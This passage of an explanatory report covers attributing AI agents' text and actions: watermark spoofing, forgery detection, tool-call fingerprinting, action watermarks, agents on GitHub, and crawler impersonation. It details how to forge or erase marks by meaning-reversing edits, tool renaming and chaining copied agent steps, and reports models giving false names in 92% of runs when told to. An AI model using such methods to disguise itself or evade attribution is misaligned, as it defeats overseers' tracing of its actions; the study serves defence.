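The third method needs no samples. Owners design watermarks to survive light editing, since otherwise anyone could remove one by changing a few words. An attacker can therefore change a few words to reverse a text's meaning and leave the watermark intact.

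If each split depends on one preceding token, replacing a word can change its own color and that of the next token. A forger who replaces five words in the text with 80 green tokens out of 200 can therefore give ten tokens new colors. On average, about four of the ten were green before and 2.5 are green by chance afterwards, so *z* falls from 4.9 to about 4.65 and the text still passes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the example of a marked text that praises an award winner as a "problem-solver" with an "outstanding character". When a forger makes her a "troublemaker" with a "questionable character", the share of green tokens drops only from 95% to 85%. Across 200 news articles, an ordinary green-list mark was easier to detect after someone reversed the sentiment (AUROC 0.99) than after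 an honest paraphrase (0.73).

The detector can't simply reject heavily edited texts. In *DualGuard* (2025), several language models inserted harmful content into marked texts, changing the wording about as much as paraphrasing did. A watermark that tolerates paraphrasing will probably tolerate such edits too.

Even more simply, the thief could ask A to write a polite delivery note and then paste it into the shop's order form by hand. The note would carry a genuine watermark because A wrote it, even though A did not place the order.

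### Traces that learned forgeries leave

Gloaguen and colleagues found a way to tell many forgeries from genuine marked text. A forger who learns from samples knows the colors of common word combinations better than those of rare ones. The owner's software has the key, so it identifies green tokens equally well in common and rare combinations.

In an invented example, half the positions in a 200-token text follow common combinations and half follow rare ones. The genuine model might use green tokens 40% of the time in each half. A forger might manage 55% after common combinations but only 25%, the chance rate, after rare ones. Both texts have 80 green tokens and a *z* of 4.9, but in the forgery the share of green tokens depends on how common the preceding combination is.

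The test measures this dependence with a correlation, *S*, between each token's color and the frequency of its combination in a large collection of web text. A genuine text can also have a correlation, however. When a phrase is so common that only one word can follow, the watermark can't influence the choice, so green tokens are rarer there. To allow for this, the owner gives the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text to the real model and has it write a new continuation. The owner then compares the two correlations:

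*Z* = (*S*₁ − *S*₂) ÷ √(1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂)

*S*₁ and *T*₁ are the correlation and length of the suspicious text, and *S*₂ and *T*₂ are those of the new one. If the real model wrote both, *Z* should usually be close to zero. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the correlations of two 500-token texts must differ by about 0.16 before the owner can call the suspicious one a forgery. If each text has 3,000 tokens, a difference of 0.07 is enough.

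The table gives the share of forgeries the test caught at that false alarm rate. The forgers used the counting method of Jovanović and colleagues or the training method of Gu and colleagues.

| Method and number of preceding tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, one | 62% | 93% | 100% |
| Counting, two | 16% | 37% | 91% |
| Counting, three | 47% | 85% | 100% |
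| Training, one | 48% | 86% | 100% |
| Training, two | 57% | 91% | 100% |

The test is reliable for long texts, but a delivery note might have only 30 tokens, so forty notes would total only 1,200. The owner can combine short texts only if they come from the same source, and the shop can't yet assume that its orders do.

The main results for the newer methods (DITTO, RLSpoofer and Zhang and colleagues' adaptive counting) don't include this test. There are reasons to expect it to catch some of them. DITTO gives common word sequences more weight, which could make the trace stronger. RLSpoofer learns from only about 50,000 marked tokens, far too few to learn the colors of rare combinations. But RLSpoofer also plants the mark selectively, and nobody has shown how that affects the correlation. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger may avoid leaving the trace by choosing queries that fill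 the gaps in its knowledge.

The test also can't expose edited text, because its green tokens were generated with the real key. Gloaguen and colleagues checked that the false alarm rate doesn't rise when people edit genuine text. That protects honest editors, but it also means that a text edited to reverse its meaning should pass as genuine.

Only someone with the key can run the test, and that is usually the company whose model is suspected of producing the text. The company could wrongly dismiss its own model's harmful output as a forgery, and the shop would have no way to check. An outside examiner with temporary access to the key and the model could give a more credible answer.

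### Watermarks designed to resist forgery

Liu and colleagues tried to make the mark disappear when the meaning changes. Their system has a language model paraphrase a finished text, while a second, smaller model reads the whole text and sets the green list according to its meaning. They trained the smaller model on groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a version with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. It learned to give the paraphrase nearly the same green list as the original, and the third text a very different one. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the mark in news articles rewritten by Llama 3.1.

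| What happened to the marked text | Ordinary green list | Green list based on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reversed sentiment | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Added hate speech | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Hostile edits reduced the mark so much that the edited texts scored lower than unmarked ones, while harmless paraphrases affected it no more than before. However, the researchers tested the same kinds of hostile edit they had used in training. A forger might instead change a dose, a date or a delivery address, which can do serious harm without affecting the tone. The experiment doesn't show whether the mark would disappear after such a change. The method also takes more computation, because the service has to write each answer twice.

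The new method also offers some protection against counting. The researchers marked one text 5,000 times and looked at the tokens that appeared most often. With an ordinary green list, 80% to 82% of these were green, compared with 53% to 66% under the new method. About half the vocabulary is green in this design, so the forger would still learn a little.

Other designs aim to give the forger less to learn from. *StealthInk* (2025) tested its own watermark against the attack by Jovanović and colleagues, and 29% of the forgeries generated from creative writing prompts passed. The detector was set to a false positive rate just under 10%, so these forgeries passed only about three times as often as ordinary text.

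A public-key signature gives stronger protection. In the publicly detectable watermark that Fairoze and colleagues proposed in 2023, the owner's software signs one stretch of text, then encodes the signature in its choice of words in the next stretch. Collecting samples doesn't help a forger, because each signature is valid only for the text it was computed from. The shop could also check a note with the public key, without relying on A's owner.

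Changing one signed word invalidates the code, so an attacker can't alter the signed text and keep the mark valid, but anyone can remove the mark with a harmless edit. Gloaguen and colleagues say that schemes designed for attribution give up other useful properties in this way, and that this loss has kept them out of practical use. A signed mark also needs enough text to hold the code, and a 30-token delivery note is probably too short. Even in a longer note, a valid code would show only that A's model wrote the words, and the thief could still have pasted them into the order form.

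## Tool calls: natural patterns and planted marks

To find out who placed the orders, the shop needs evidence from the agent's actions as well as its text. An agent acts through tool calls, short structured requests such as `search_products("kettle")` that its harness carries out. The shop sees only the resulting web requests to its site, not the calls themselves.

There is little evidence that natural patterns in tool calls identify a model. The three most detailed studies date from the autumn of 2026, and none of them had one agent copy another's tool calls.

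### How models deal with failures and conflicts

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified models by how they recover from errors. The researchers told an agent to pass an awkward string, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle, to a tool unchanged. Models divide such strings into tokens differently, and some then write a malformed call that the tool rejects. The harness returns the error and the agent tries again. For each candidate model, the researchers had measured how often each kind of error occurred and how often one kind of repair followed another. Their classifier picks the model that makes the observed sequence of errors and repairs most probable.

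The repairs are most useful for telling related models apart. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 split text the same way, so the first error alone couldn't distinguish them. But the small version often cut the string short and failed again, while the large one more often escaped the troublesome character and succeeded. Including the repairs raised accuracy on this pair from 50% to 93%. Among all six candidate models, accuracy was 65% with one string, 93% with ten and 96% with fifty. A classifier that counted the repairs but ignored their order reached only 77%.

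All six models date from 2024 and ran in the same harness. The paper calls its test adversarial, but the adversary only instructed five of the models to claim to be GPT-4o. A dishonest seller passing off a cheap model as GPT-4o could also correct the model's malformed calls before they reach the customer's harness. Zhao and colleagues chose strings that GPT-4o normally copies without error, so the corrected trace would contain the clean first attempts expected of GPT-4o.

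*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang et al.) presents LIDAR, a test that gives a coding agent three small, ordinary programming tasks, each in two versions. In one of the six versions, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the agent can either retry or look for a cause. In another, an outdated test contradicts the instructions. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit, and compares them with samples from known models.

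LIDAR identified the right model out of 24 candidates 91% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 96% in mini-swe-agent and 99% in OpenHands. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time. The researchers collected separate samples for each harness and didn't test LIDAR on an unknown harness. In an open-set test, LIDAR attributed 12% to 15% of samples from unfamiliar models to known models. It also rejected or misidentified about a quarter of the samples from known models.

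An imitator would have many habits to copy. The most informative group of measurements supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence in a typical identification, and it took 25 to 31 groups to supply 80%. But a seller could train a cheap model on complete runs of the advertised one without listing those habits, much as GhostPrint trained small models on a larger model's replies. Wang and colleagues leave this kind of imitation to future work.

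An investigator may also have too few runs to get a stable fingerprint. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compared 126 combinations of framework and model on software tasks. It used the median of hundreds of runs as each combination's fingerprint, because no single run gave a stable one.

### What an attacked server can learn

Like the shop, a server under attack sees an agent's requests but not the calls inside the agent's harness. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers that get more evidence from those requests. One decoy releases its bait only after the visitor files a change request containing several short texts, such as an implementation plan and a notice to the control room. It also requires the visitor to state which model it is using.

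With 15 candidate models, the text alone identified the right one 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with 7% for guessing. Accuracy held up fairly well in a harness that was missing from the training data, at 41% and 51%. By contrast, Lugoloobi and colleagues could hardly recognize models by their browsing habits in a new harness. Combining the text with the model names that agents gave raised accuracy to 90–92%.

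When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92% of runs. Identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8% accuracy, while identification from the text was still right 77% of the time. The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if it belongs to a model for which writing samples are available, which brought accuracy back to 79%. But this worked because all three false names belonged to models without samples. An attacker who wanted to frame one of the 15 known models could give its name and pass this check. A safer rule would require the name to match the writing.

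The decoys can also identify the harness. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, each in its own format, so the format of a shortened password in a later request reveals the harness. Another decoy delays its answer to one request by 150 seconds to measure how long the visitor waits, and checks whether the visitor sends several requests at once. Such clues identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. However, they mostly reflect default settings, which anyone can change in an open-source harness.

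Pasquini and colleagues also describe Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay that identified the family of an attacking model from its shell commands in 98% of sessions. The test covered seven models in a single scenario, which was also in the training data.

### Why text watermarks disappear in tool calls

A planted mark could give stronger evidence, but text watermarks work badly for tool calls. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may write many tokens while choosing a tool, and that a watermark favoring some of those tokens mostly affects the wording rather than the choice. The observer receives only the call, so most of the marked wording is lost.

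In an example from *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes that Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration, but the platform records only a bookmark and a tag.

A tool call by itself is usually too short and rigid to hold a watermark. Once an agent has picked a product, there is only one way to write `add_to_cart(4417)`. Zhao and colleagues add that a watermark can break the strict format that tools require.

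### Marking the choice of action

Researchers therefore put the watermark in the agent's choice of actions. Agent Guide, a 2025 method that shares some authors with AgentMark, uses the key and the step number to favor some of the available actions, much as a green list favors some tokens. The detector counts how often the agent took a favored action.

In an invented example, a shopping agent has four possible next steps, and the key favors comparing prices and adding to the cart. The third column multiplies the weights of those two steps by 7.4, the strength Huang and colleagues used when they tested this kind of mark.

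| Next action | Agent's own probability | Probability with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Read reviews | 40% | 11% |
| Compare prices (favored) | 30% | 62% |
| Check delivery | 20% | 6% |
| Add to cart (favored) | 10% | 21% |

The chance of a favored action rises from 40% to 83%, but the agent also becomes twice as likely to fill the cart before checking delivery. Such changes can add up over a long task. On one set of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, this kind of mark cut the success rate from 89.5% to 78.8%. On a second set, the success rate fell only from 96.8% to 94.5%.

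AgentMark, which appeared in January 2026, keeps the probabilities as they are. It asks the agent to list them, then uses the key and a hidden message to control the random draw. To do this, it splits the list into sets in which every action is equally likely:

| Set of actions | Chance of drawing this set | Bits of the message it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Read reviews | 10% | 0 |
| Read reviews, compare prices | 20% | 1 |
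| Read reviews, compare prices, check delivery | 30% | 1 or 2 |
| All four | 40% | 2 |

Drawing a set and then an action from it gives each action its original probability. The probability of comparing prices is 20% × 1/2 + 30% × 1/3 + 40% × 1/4 = 30%.

If the key selects all four actions, the next two bits of the message, say 10, determine which one the agent takes. The owner has the key and the logged probabilities, so it can repeat the calculation and read 10 from the action. With this method, the success rate on the first set of household tasks was 89.3%, almost the same as without a mark.

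### Forced choices carry no mark

In the example, a step carries about 1.5 bits on average. If the agent had a 97% chance of reading the reviews and a 1% chance of taking each other action, a step would carry only 0.08 bits. If only one action were possible, the step would carry none. Much of a purchase is like this, because an agent that has filled the cart and entered an address can do little except pay.

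AgentMark carried about 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step in ALFWorld, but only 0.49 per step, or about 4.9 per task, in ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use web services. A 128-bit identifier, plus eight bits to keep the false positive rate below 1%, would therefore take about 28 ToolBench tasks by the same agent.

Reading the mark also requires an accurate record of the agent's situation at every step. When Huang and colleagues reworded what the agent had observed without changing its meaning, they recovered the right bits from only 17% of the marked steps. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* that this test kept each step's key fixed. AgentMark normally computes that key from the logged situation, so rewording a real log could lower recovery further.

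### Marks that survive missing steps

Agent Guide's detector relies on the step number, so if one log entry is missing, it checks every later action against the wrong favored set. SeqWM, which An and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the last three actions instead. For example, whenever an agent has just searched, opened a product and read its reviews, the key favors the same next actions. The detector can then check each run of four actions separately, and a missing entry spoils at most four of those runs.

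To decide whether a log contains suspiciously many favored actions, the detector scores it again with 1,000 random wrong keys. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of wrong keys that score at least as high as the true key) ÷ 1,001

An and colleagues tested three small models in three environments. In eight of the nine combinations, the *p*-value was about 0.001, the lowest possible, and in the ninth it was 0.010. Detection declined gradually as they deleted more actions, while Agent Guide's detection collapsed after a few deletions.

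The wrong keys give a valid false positive rate only for logs unrelated to the true key. An imitator who copies actions from A's marked logs also copies the key's influence on them, so that rate doesn't apply to the imitator's logs. According to Ji and colleagues, earlier researchers studied only whether someone could remove an agent watermark, not whether someone could forge one. Huang and colleagues tried to read AgentMark's message with wrong keys, but this tests only a forger who guesses.

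### Renamed tools

SeqWM and AgentMark both use the exact names of actions, so someone could hide the mark by renaming the tools in a log. Ji and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model worked on 600 ToolBench tasks, and the researchers grouped its logs into 30 batches of 20. Another model then rewrote the name and description of every tool.

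They solve this by marking groups of similar tools. An embedding model sorted 2,128 tools into 100 groups by meaning, so `search_products` and a new name such as `find_items` would normally be in the same group. The detector checks which group follows which. The table gives the share of batches in which the detector found the mark, at a false positive rate of 1%. Each range covers all five models.

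| What happened to the log | Mark on exact names | Mark on groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 71–84% |
| Renamed tools | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% |

Grouping tools helps only if someone renames them, and the groups kept at most half of the information that the choice of individual tools could carry. The marked agents also departed from their preferred choice in 17% to 28% of steps. The ToolBench agents received no real results from their tools, so the experiment can't show whether these departures would have spoiled the tasks.

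In the same study, Ji and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, which did better. The embedding model matched each renamed tool to its original, and the detector then looked for a mark on exact names. With logs from the smallest Qwen model, it found the mark in 99% of the renamed batches, compared with 53% for a mark on groups. Both methods need the original tool list and an embedding model, so matching the names first seems the better choice against renaming alone.

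Groups outperformed unmatched exact names by more in ALFWorld, with rates of 92% to 97% for groups and 0% to 1% for exact names. But with other embedding models or numbers of groups, detection after renaming ranged from 36% to 96%.

### Forging the mark with new actions

Forgery is easy when anyone can reconstruct the groups. If the embedding model is public, a forger can sort the tools into the same groups that A's owner used. If A's log shows that A keeps choosing price-comparison tools, the forger can infer that the key favors that group and use any tool in it, even ones A never used. In the test by Ji and colleagues, a forger who had seen one marked log fooled this kind of detector every time.

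They then used a key to make the grouping secret. An embedding places each tool at a point in a space with many dimensions, and the key defines random planes that cut through this space. Each tool gets a code based on which side of each plane it is on, and the software combines this code with the key to decide whether to favor the tool. Ji and colleagues prove that a forger who has never seen a tool's code in use can do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether the key favors that tool, apart from the tiny chance of guessing the key.

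The protection depends on the number of planes. Eight planes give at most 256 codes, so about 98% of the forger's new actions shared a code with an action it had already seen, and forgery succeeded 21% of the time. With 64 planes, only 0.2% shared a code and forgery succeeded 1.2% of the time. Unmarked logs passed this detector about 2% of the time, so the forger gained nothing by studying A's logs. This result is for ToolBench with the main embedding model, and in the five other combinations of benchmark and embedding model, forgery succeeded 1.6% to 9.2% of the time.

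Ji and colleagues ran this test with different settings from the renaming test, and one design probably can't do well on both. Renaming moved a tool's embedding by 0.43 on average. If embeddings have length 1, as they usually do, a random plane would separate the old and new positions about 14% of the time. With 64 planes, the chance that none separates them is less than one in 10,000, so a typical renamed tool would almost certainly get a new code and lose the mark. With eight planes, it would keep its code about 30% of the time, but forgery would be much easier.

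### Replaying the victim's own steps

A secret grouping doesn't help when the forger copies steps that A took, because the forger doesn't have to predict anything. Suppose one of A's logged runs goes from a search to opening a product, another from opening a product to reading reviews, and a third from reading reviews to adding to the cart. A forger can chain these pairs into a run that A never made, and a detector that looks at pairs will find A's mark in every pair.

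Ji and colleagues tried this on all five models, along with other ways of copying:

| What the forger did | Accepted as A's |
|---|---|
| Used each action as often as A did, without copying the order | 1–2% |
| Copied A's steps and shuffled them (one model only) | 0% |
| Copied unbroken stretches of A's steps | 62–94% |
| Chained pairs of steps from A's logs | 76–98% |
| Nothing (A's genuine logs) | 88–98% |

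For three of the five models, the detector accepted chained forgeries more often than genuine logs.

A forger who mixes in its own steps succeeds less often. In batches that copied A in stretches of five steps, the success rate was 44% when three-quarters of the steps came from A, 12% when half did and 4% when a quarter did. But with three independent attempts at 44%, a forger has an 82% chance of passing at least once. The owner can make repeated attempts harder by checking each suspicious log for near-copies of the owner's records.

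The next table tests a detector that looks further back against a forger who keeps chaining pairs and one who knows about the change and copies longer sequences.

| Earlier actions the detector considers | Forger who still chains pairs | Forger who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 91% |
| 2 | 8% | 98% |
| 3 | 1% | 85% |
| 5 | 1% | 73% |

The informed forger does somewhat worse against the longest sequences only because A's logs don't contain a continuation for every step, and a larger collection of logs would presumably help the forger. Considering more earlier actions also makes the detector more sensitive to missing steps. With 30% of steps missing, it recognized 48% of genuine batches when it considered one earlier action but only 24% when it considered three.

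Ji and colleagues consider it correct to attribute an exact replay to A, since A did produce those steps. This is reasonable for an owner who wants to show that someone has reused its logs, but it doesn't help the shop, which needs to know who placed these particular orders.

The researchers didn't check whether the copied sequences would work as real tasks. A thief needs them to work, but an ordinary purchase follows steps that A has probably taken many times. Someone who only wants to plant a false log doesn't need working steps. The researchers also didn't test any commercial models. They used 30 batches per model, so one batch changes a result by about three percentage points.

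Stopping replay will be hard without making the mark more fragile. To survive gaps in a log, a mark has to be readable from a few steps at a time, and a forger can copy those steps. AgentMark computes each step's key from the agent's whole situation, so a copied step would probably be unreadable anywhere else. But rewording the log can therefore make the mark unreadable to its owner too.

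## What has been seen outside the laboratory, and what signatures add

Experimenters can label traces because they run the agents themselves. Anyone who studies agents on the public web has to establish the source of a trace in some other way, such as from an account name, a planted web page or a server log.

In some public cases the deceiver used a false name, in others gave no name, and in others put a false label on genuine output. None of these cases shows one agent copying another's behavior.

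### Coding agents on GitHub

Coding agents leave a large public record on the code-sharing site GitHub. They propose changes there as pull requests, each with a title, a description and one or more commits that have their own messages. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 measurements such as the length of the commit messages. Its weighted F1 was 0.97, but OpenAI Codex had submitted 65% of the requests, and the unweighted average F1 across the five agents was about 0.89. The classifier did worst on Claude Code, the rarest agent. It identified only 57% of Claude Code's requests, and 18% of the requests it attributed to Claude Code came from other agents.

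The labels came from the AIDev dataset, which identifies each agent differently. Claude Code works under the developer's own account, so AIDev identifies it only by a line in its commits that credits Claude as co-author. If that line affects the features a classifier uses, the classifier may only be detecting the same line that AIDev used to assign the label.

A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), excluded such credit lines from the classifier's input, along with tool names, links and template text. The table gives F1 scores for a version that used only descriptions and commit messages.

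| Agent | How AIDev knows the source | F1 without markers | F1 with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Its platform's link to GitHub | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| GitHub Copilot | Its own bot account | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | Its own bot account | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | The name recorded on its commits | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | The credit line | 0.446 | 0.717 |

Deleting the markers that credit Codex or Copilot does almost nothing to hide their use, because they can still be recognized by their behavior. Copilot, for instance, starts 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code is much harder to recognize once its users stop crediting it.

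The code itself revealed little. On a more balanced sample, F1 was 0.59 using the code alone and 0.89 using the descriptions and commit messages. An agent editing an existing project probably has to follow that project's style, unlike the models that wrote whole JavaScript programs in the experiment described earlier.

The follow-up also corrected a mistake about Codex. The first study reported that Codex writes unusually detailed commit messages, but they are typically 35 characters long, the shortest of the five. The first classifier's results showed that multi-line messages helped to identify Codex, but not whether Codex wrote more or fewer of them. Credit lines had distorted this measurement too, by making one-line messages count as multi-line. Removing them cut Copilot's share of multi-line messages from 55% to 2%.

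Recognition also declined over time. When Ghaleb trained the text classifier on the earliest 70% of the requests and tested it on the rest, macro F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.75, although the whole dataset covered only about seven months. The full system had an AUROC of 0.84 on agents missing from the training data. Ghaleb considers that good enough for sending a request to a reviewer but not for deciding who wrote it.

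Account names are unreliable as well. The AIDev dataset labels pull requests by account, and 334 of the 6,618 it labels as human openly credited an AI tool. The true number of agent-written requests labeled as human is probably higher, since other developers may have deleted the credit.

Ghaleb discusses how someone might tell an agent to write in a plainer style, but tests neither evasion nor impersonation. A simple impersonation would be easy to attempt, because anyone can name a first commit "Initial plan" or paste in Claude's credit line. Larger surveys depend on such markers. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) uses text markers and company-controlled accounts to identify 2.8 million pull requests by agents. Only 98 of its 4.1 million review entries matched more than one agent, usually because one agent had quoted another's marker. But an entry with a single false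 credit line would also match only one agent, so it would look genuine. A company's bot account is harder to fake because the impersonator would need access to it.

### Crawlers under other names

The scanners that called themselves ClaudeBot while hunting for passwords gave a false name in a request header. A site can often detect this by checking whether the request came from an IP address published by the real crawler's operator. A mismatch shows that the name is false but doesn't identify the sender. There is no sign that the scanners imitated ClaudeBot's behavior, and collecting text doesn't require looking for password files.

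Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, is instead about crawlers that allegedly did not identify themselves. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, described a test on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. Each site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit, forbade all automated access. The sites also blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When the researchers asked Perplexity about these sites, it still gave details of their content.

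Cloudflare reports that a second crawler visited after the first was blocked. It identified itself as ordinary Chrome on a Mac and kept changing its internet address. Once Cloudflare blocked this crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lost details from the original pages. This is good evidence that the crawler was fetching pages for Perplexity, and it doesn't depend on recognizing a behavioral fingerprint.

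Cloudflare's larger claim is harder to check. The company attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day, across tens of thousands of domains, to the same hidden crawler, using machine learning and network signals that it didn't publish. Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that this traffic came from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that fewer than 45,000 of its own requests a day went through BrowserBase. If so, at least 98.5% of the requests that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity came from somebody else.

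Perplexity's reply doesn't mention the test domains, and both companies could be partly right. Perplexity may have fetched the test pages through a rented browser, and Cloudflare may have mistaken the browser service's fingerprint for Perplexity's. TollBit (2025), a company that tracks AI traffic for publishers, says that visitors from such services usually look like standard Chromium, so many customers would share nearly the same fingerprint. The shop could make the same mistake if agent A ran in rented browsers, because other agents in those browsers might click and type the same way.

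The evidence shows evasion, not impersonation of another agent. The hidden crawler used Chrome's name, but it apparently imitated an ordinary visitor only in its name and addresses. Cloudflare's system scored all of this traffic as automated, and none of it passed Cloudflare's tests for suspected bots.

### Claude Code and Comet

Some coding tools also used a false name, presenting themselves as Claude Code to get flat-rate prices. According to The Frontair View's *The Control Paradox*, tools such as OpenCode sent headers that made Anthropic's servers treat them as the official program. The true origin of the requests wasn't hard to establish, since OpenCode is open source and anyone can read what it sends.

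Anthropic blocked these tools on January 9, 2026. According to VentureBeat, an Anthropic engineer said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness" and acknowledged that the new filters had also banned some accounts by mistake. In February, Anthropic changed its terms to limit subscription logins to its own applications, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. By May, it was allowing outside harnesses on paid plans again, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Customers could then use another harness openly, which presumably reduced the incentive to impersonate Claude Code. If a service checks more headers but leaves the incentive in place, tool makers may start copying the official program's behavior as well.

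Amazon's case against Perplexity is about an agent that didn't announce itself, the Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) explains that Comet's requests appear to come from the user's own computer and carry Chrome's name, because Comet is built on Chromium. Comet therefore looks like Chrome without copying anyone's clicks. The FP-Agent classifier could still recognize Comet by its behavior in the experiment described earlier.

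Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whether Amazon could keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site, not about which product had made the visits. A court barred Comet's shopping tools from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4 because Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, it is the user who visits the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

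The ruling concerned a preliminary ban and didn't settle the whole case. Still, if other courts also treat the user as the visitor, the shop will benefit less from identifying the product and have more reason to find out who was using it.

### Claude's answers under other companies' names

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused two Chinese AI companies of passing off Claude's answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the answers to people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek hadn't responded to a request sent outside office hours.

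Anthropic could be certain that Claude had written the answers because the requests reached its own servers, but it needs other evidence to identify who sent the requests. In an earlier disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it said it had used request metadata to trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In its September report, Anthropic names the companies with high confidence but doesn't publish enough for an outsider to repeat the work. It also competes with the companies it accuses.

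An account network alone doesn't identify the company using it, because several organizations can hide behind it at once, as they can behind a rented browser service. Anthropic found that some accounts in a network used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Nobody needed to imitate Claude here, because Claude had written the falsely labeled text. A good style classifier would have attributed the text to Claude, but it couldn't have shown why the text looked like Claude's. When Ko and colleagues' classifier attributed most of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude, for example, the model could have been trained on Claude's answers, or a service could have passed them on. Xiaomi seems to have only trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations to Claude to collect training data, but that Anthropic found no sign of Xiaomi serving Claude's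 answers to those customers.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified coding harnesses such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then forwarded the matching requests from selected users. An auditor who sent questions without a harness would presumably have reached DeepSeek's own model and missed the deception.

The audits of shadow APIs looked for the opposite fraud, a cheaper model sold under a better one's name. In both cases, customers can't tell from the label which model is answering or who receives their data. One engineer who thought he was using Kimi sent internal code and working passwords from several companies, and Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded them.

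### Successful imitations go uncounted

Each of these cases came to light because the deception failed somewhere. If an imitation succeeds, the site records an ordinary visit from the agent being imitated, and nobody reports it.

Suppose 200 visits to the shop in one year imitate A, and the shop's classifier accepts 60% of them (these figures are invented). The shop then finds 80 suspicious visits and files the other 120 under A. If the imitators improve and 90% of another 200 visits pass the next year, the shop finds only 20. It might conclude from its records that the problem had shrunk by three-quarters, although successful imitations had risen from 120 to 180.

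The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely imitate each other's behavior. A better reason to think such imitation may be rare for now is that a false name or a generic browser is often enough. Kang and colleagues cite research showing that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block AI crawlers. Even sites that do may check little more than names and addresses. Counts of named bots also leave out much of the traffic. According to Akamai's *AI Pulse*, scrapers that try to avoid detection generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots, though Akamai sells protection against such traffic.

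The shop could estimate how many imitators it misses by sending some of its own. If it caught 20 out of 50, its detection rate would be 40%, so 80 real detections would suggest about 200 real attempts. This assumes that the fraudsters' imitators are no better than the shop's, which the shop can't check.

### How an agent signs a request

Copying an agent's habits doesn't help an impersonator compute its cryptographic signature. HTTP Message Signatures is a general standard for signing parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, applies that standard to bots and agents.

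Before A visits any site, its operator publishes its public key in a standard place on its own website. Suppose A now asks the shop for a page about kettles. The signing takes three steps:

1. A's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. In this example they are the shop's domain name and the header that says where to find A's public key.
2. It writes those parts into a short text, together with the time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a label for the purpose.
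3. It computes the signature from this text and the private key, then adds three headers to the request.

| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The website where A's operator publishes its public keys |
| `Signature-Input` | The list of signed parts, the two times, the key's identifier and the label `web-bot-auth` |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and rebuilds the short text from the request it received. It then checks that the signature matches that text and hasn't expired. Changing any signed part of the request changes the text, so the check fails.

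Including the domain name in the signed text stops another website from reusing a request it received from A, because the name would be wrong. But someone who copied a request meant for the shop could still send it to the shop again until it expired. To prevent this, A can include a new random number in each request, and the shop can reject any request that repeats a number.

The signature protects only the listed parts of the request. In this example it doesn't cover the page A asked for, and it wouldn't cover the delivery address in an order form unless A's software added the form's contents to the list. Encryption normally stops strangers from changing a request in transit, but an intermediary that decrypts the traffic could alter an unsigned address and leave the signature valid.

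### What a valid signature proves

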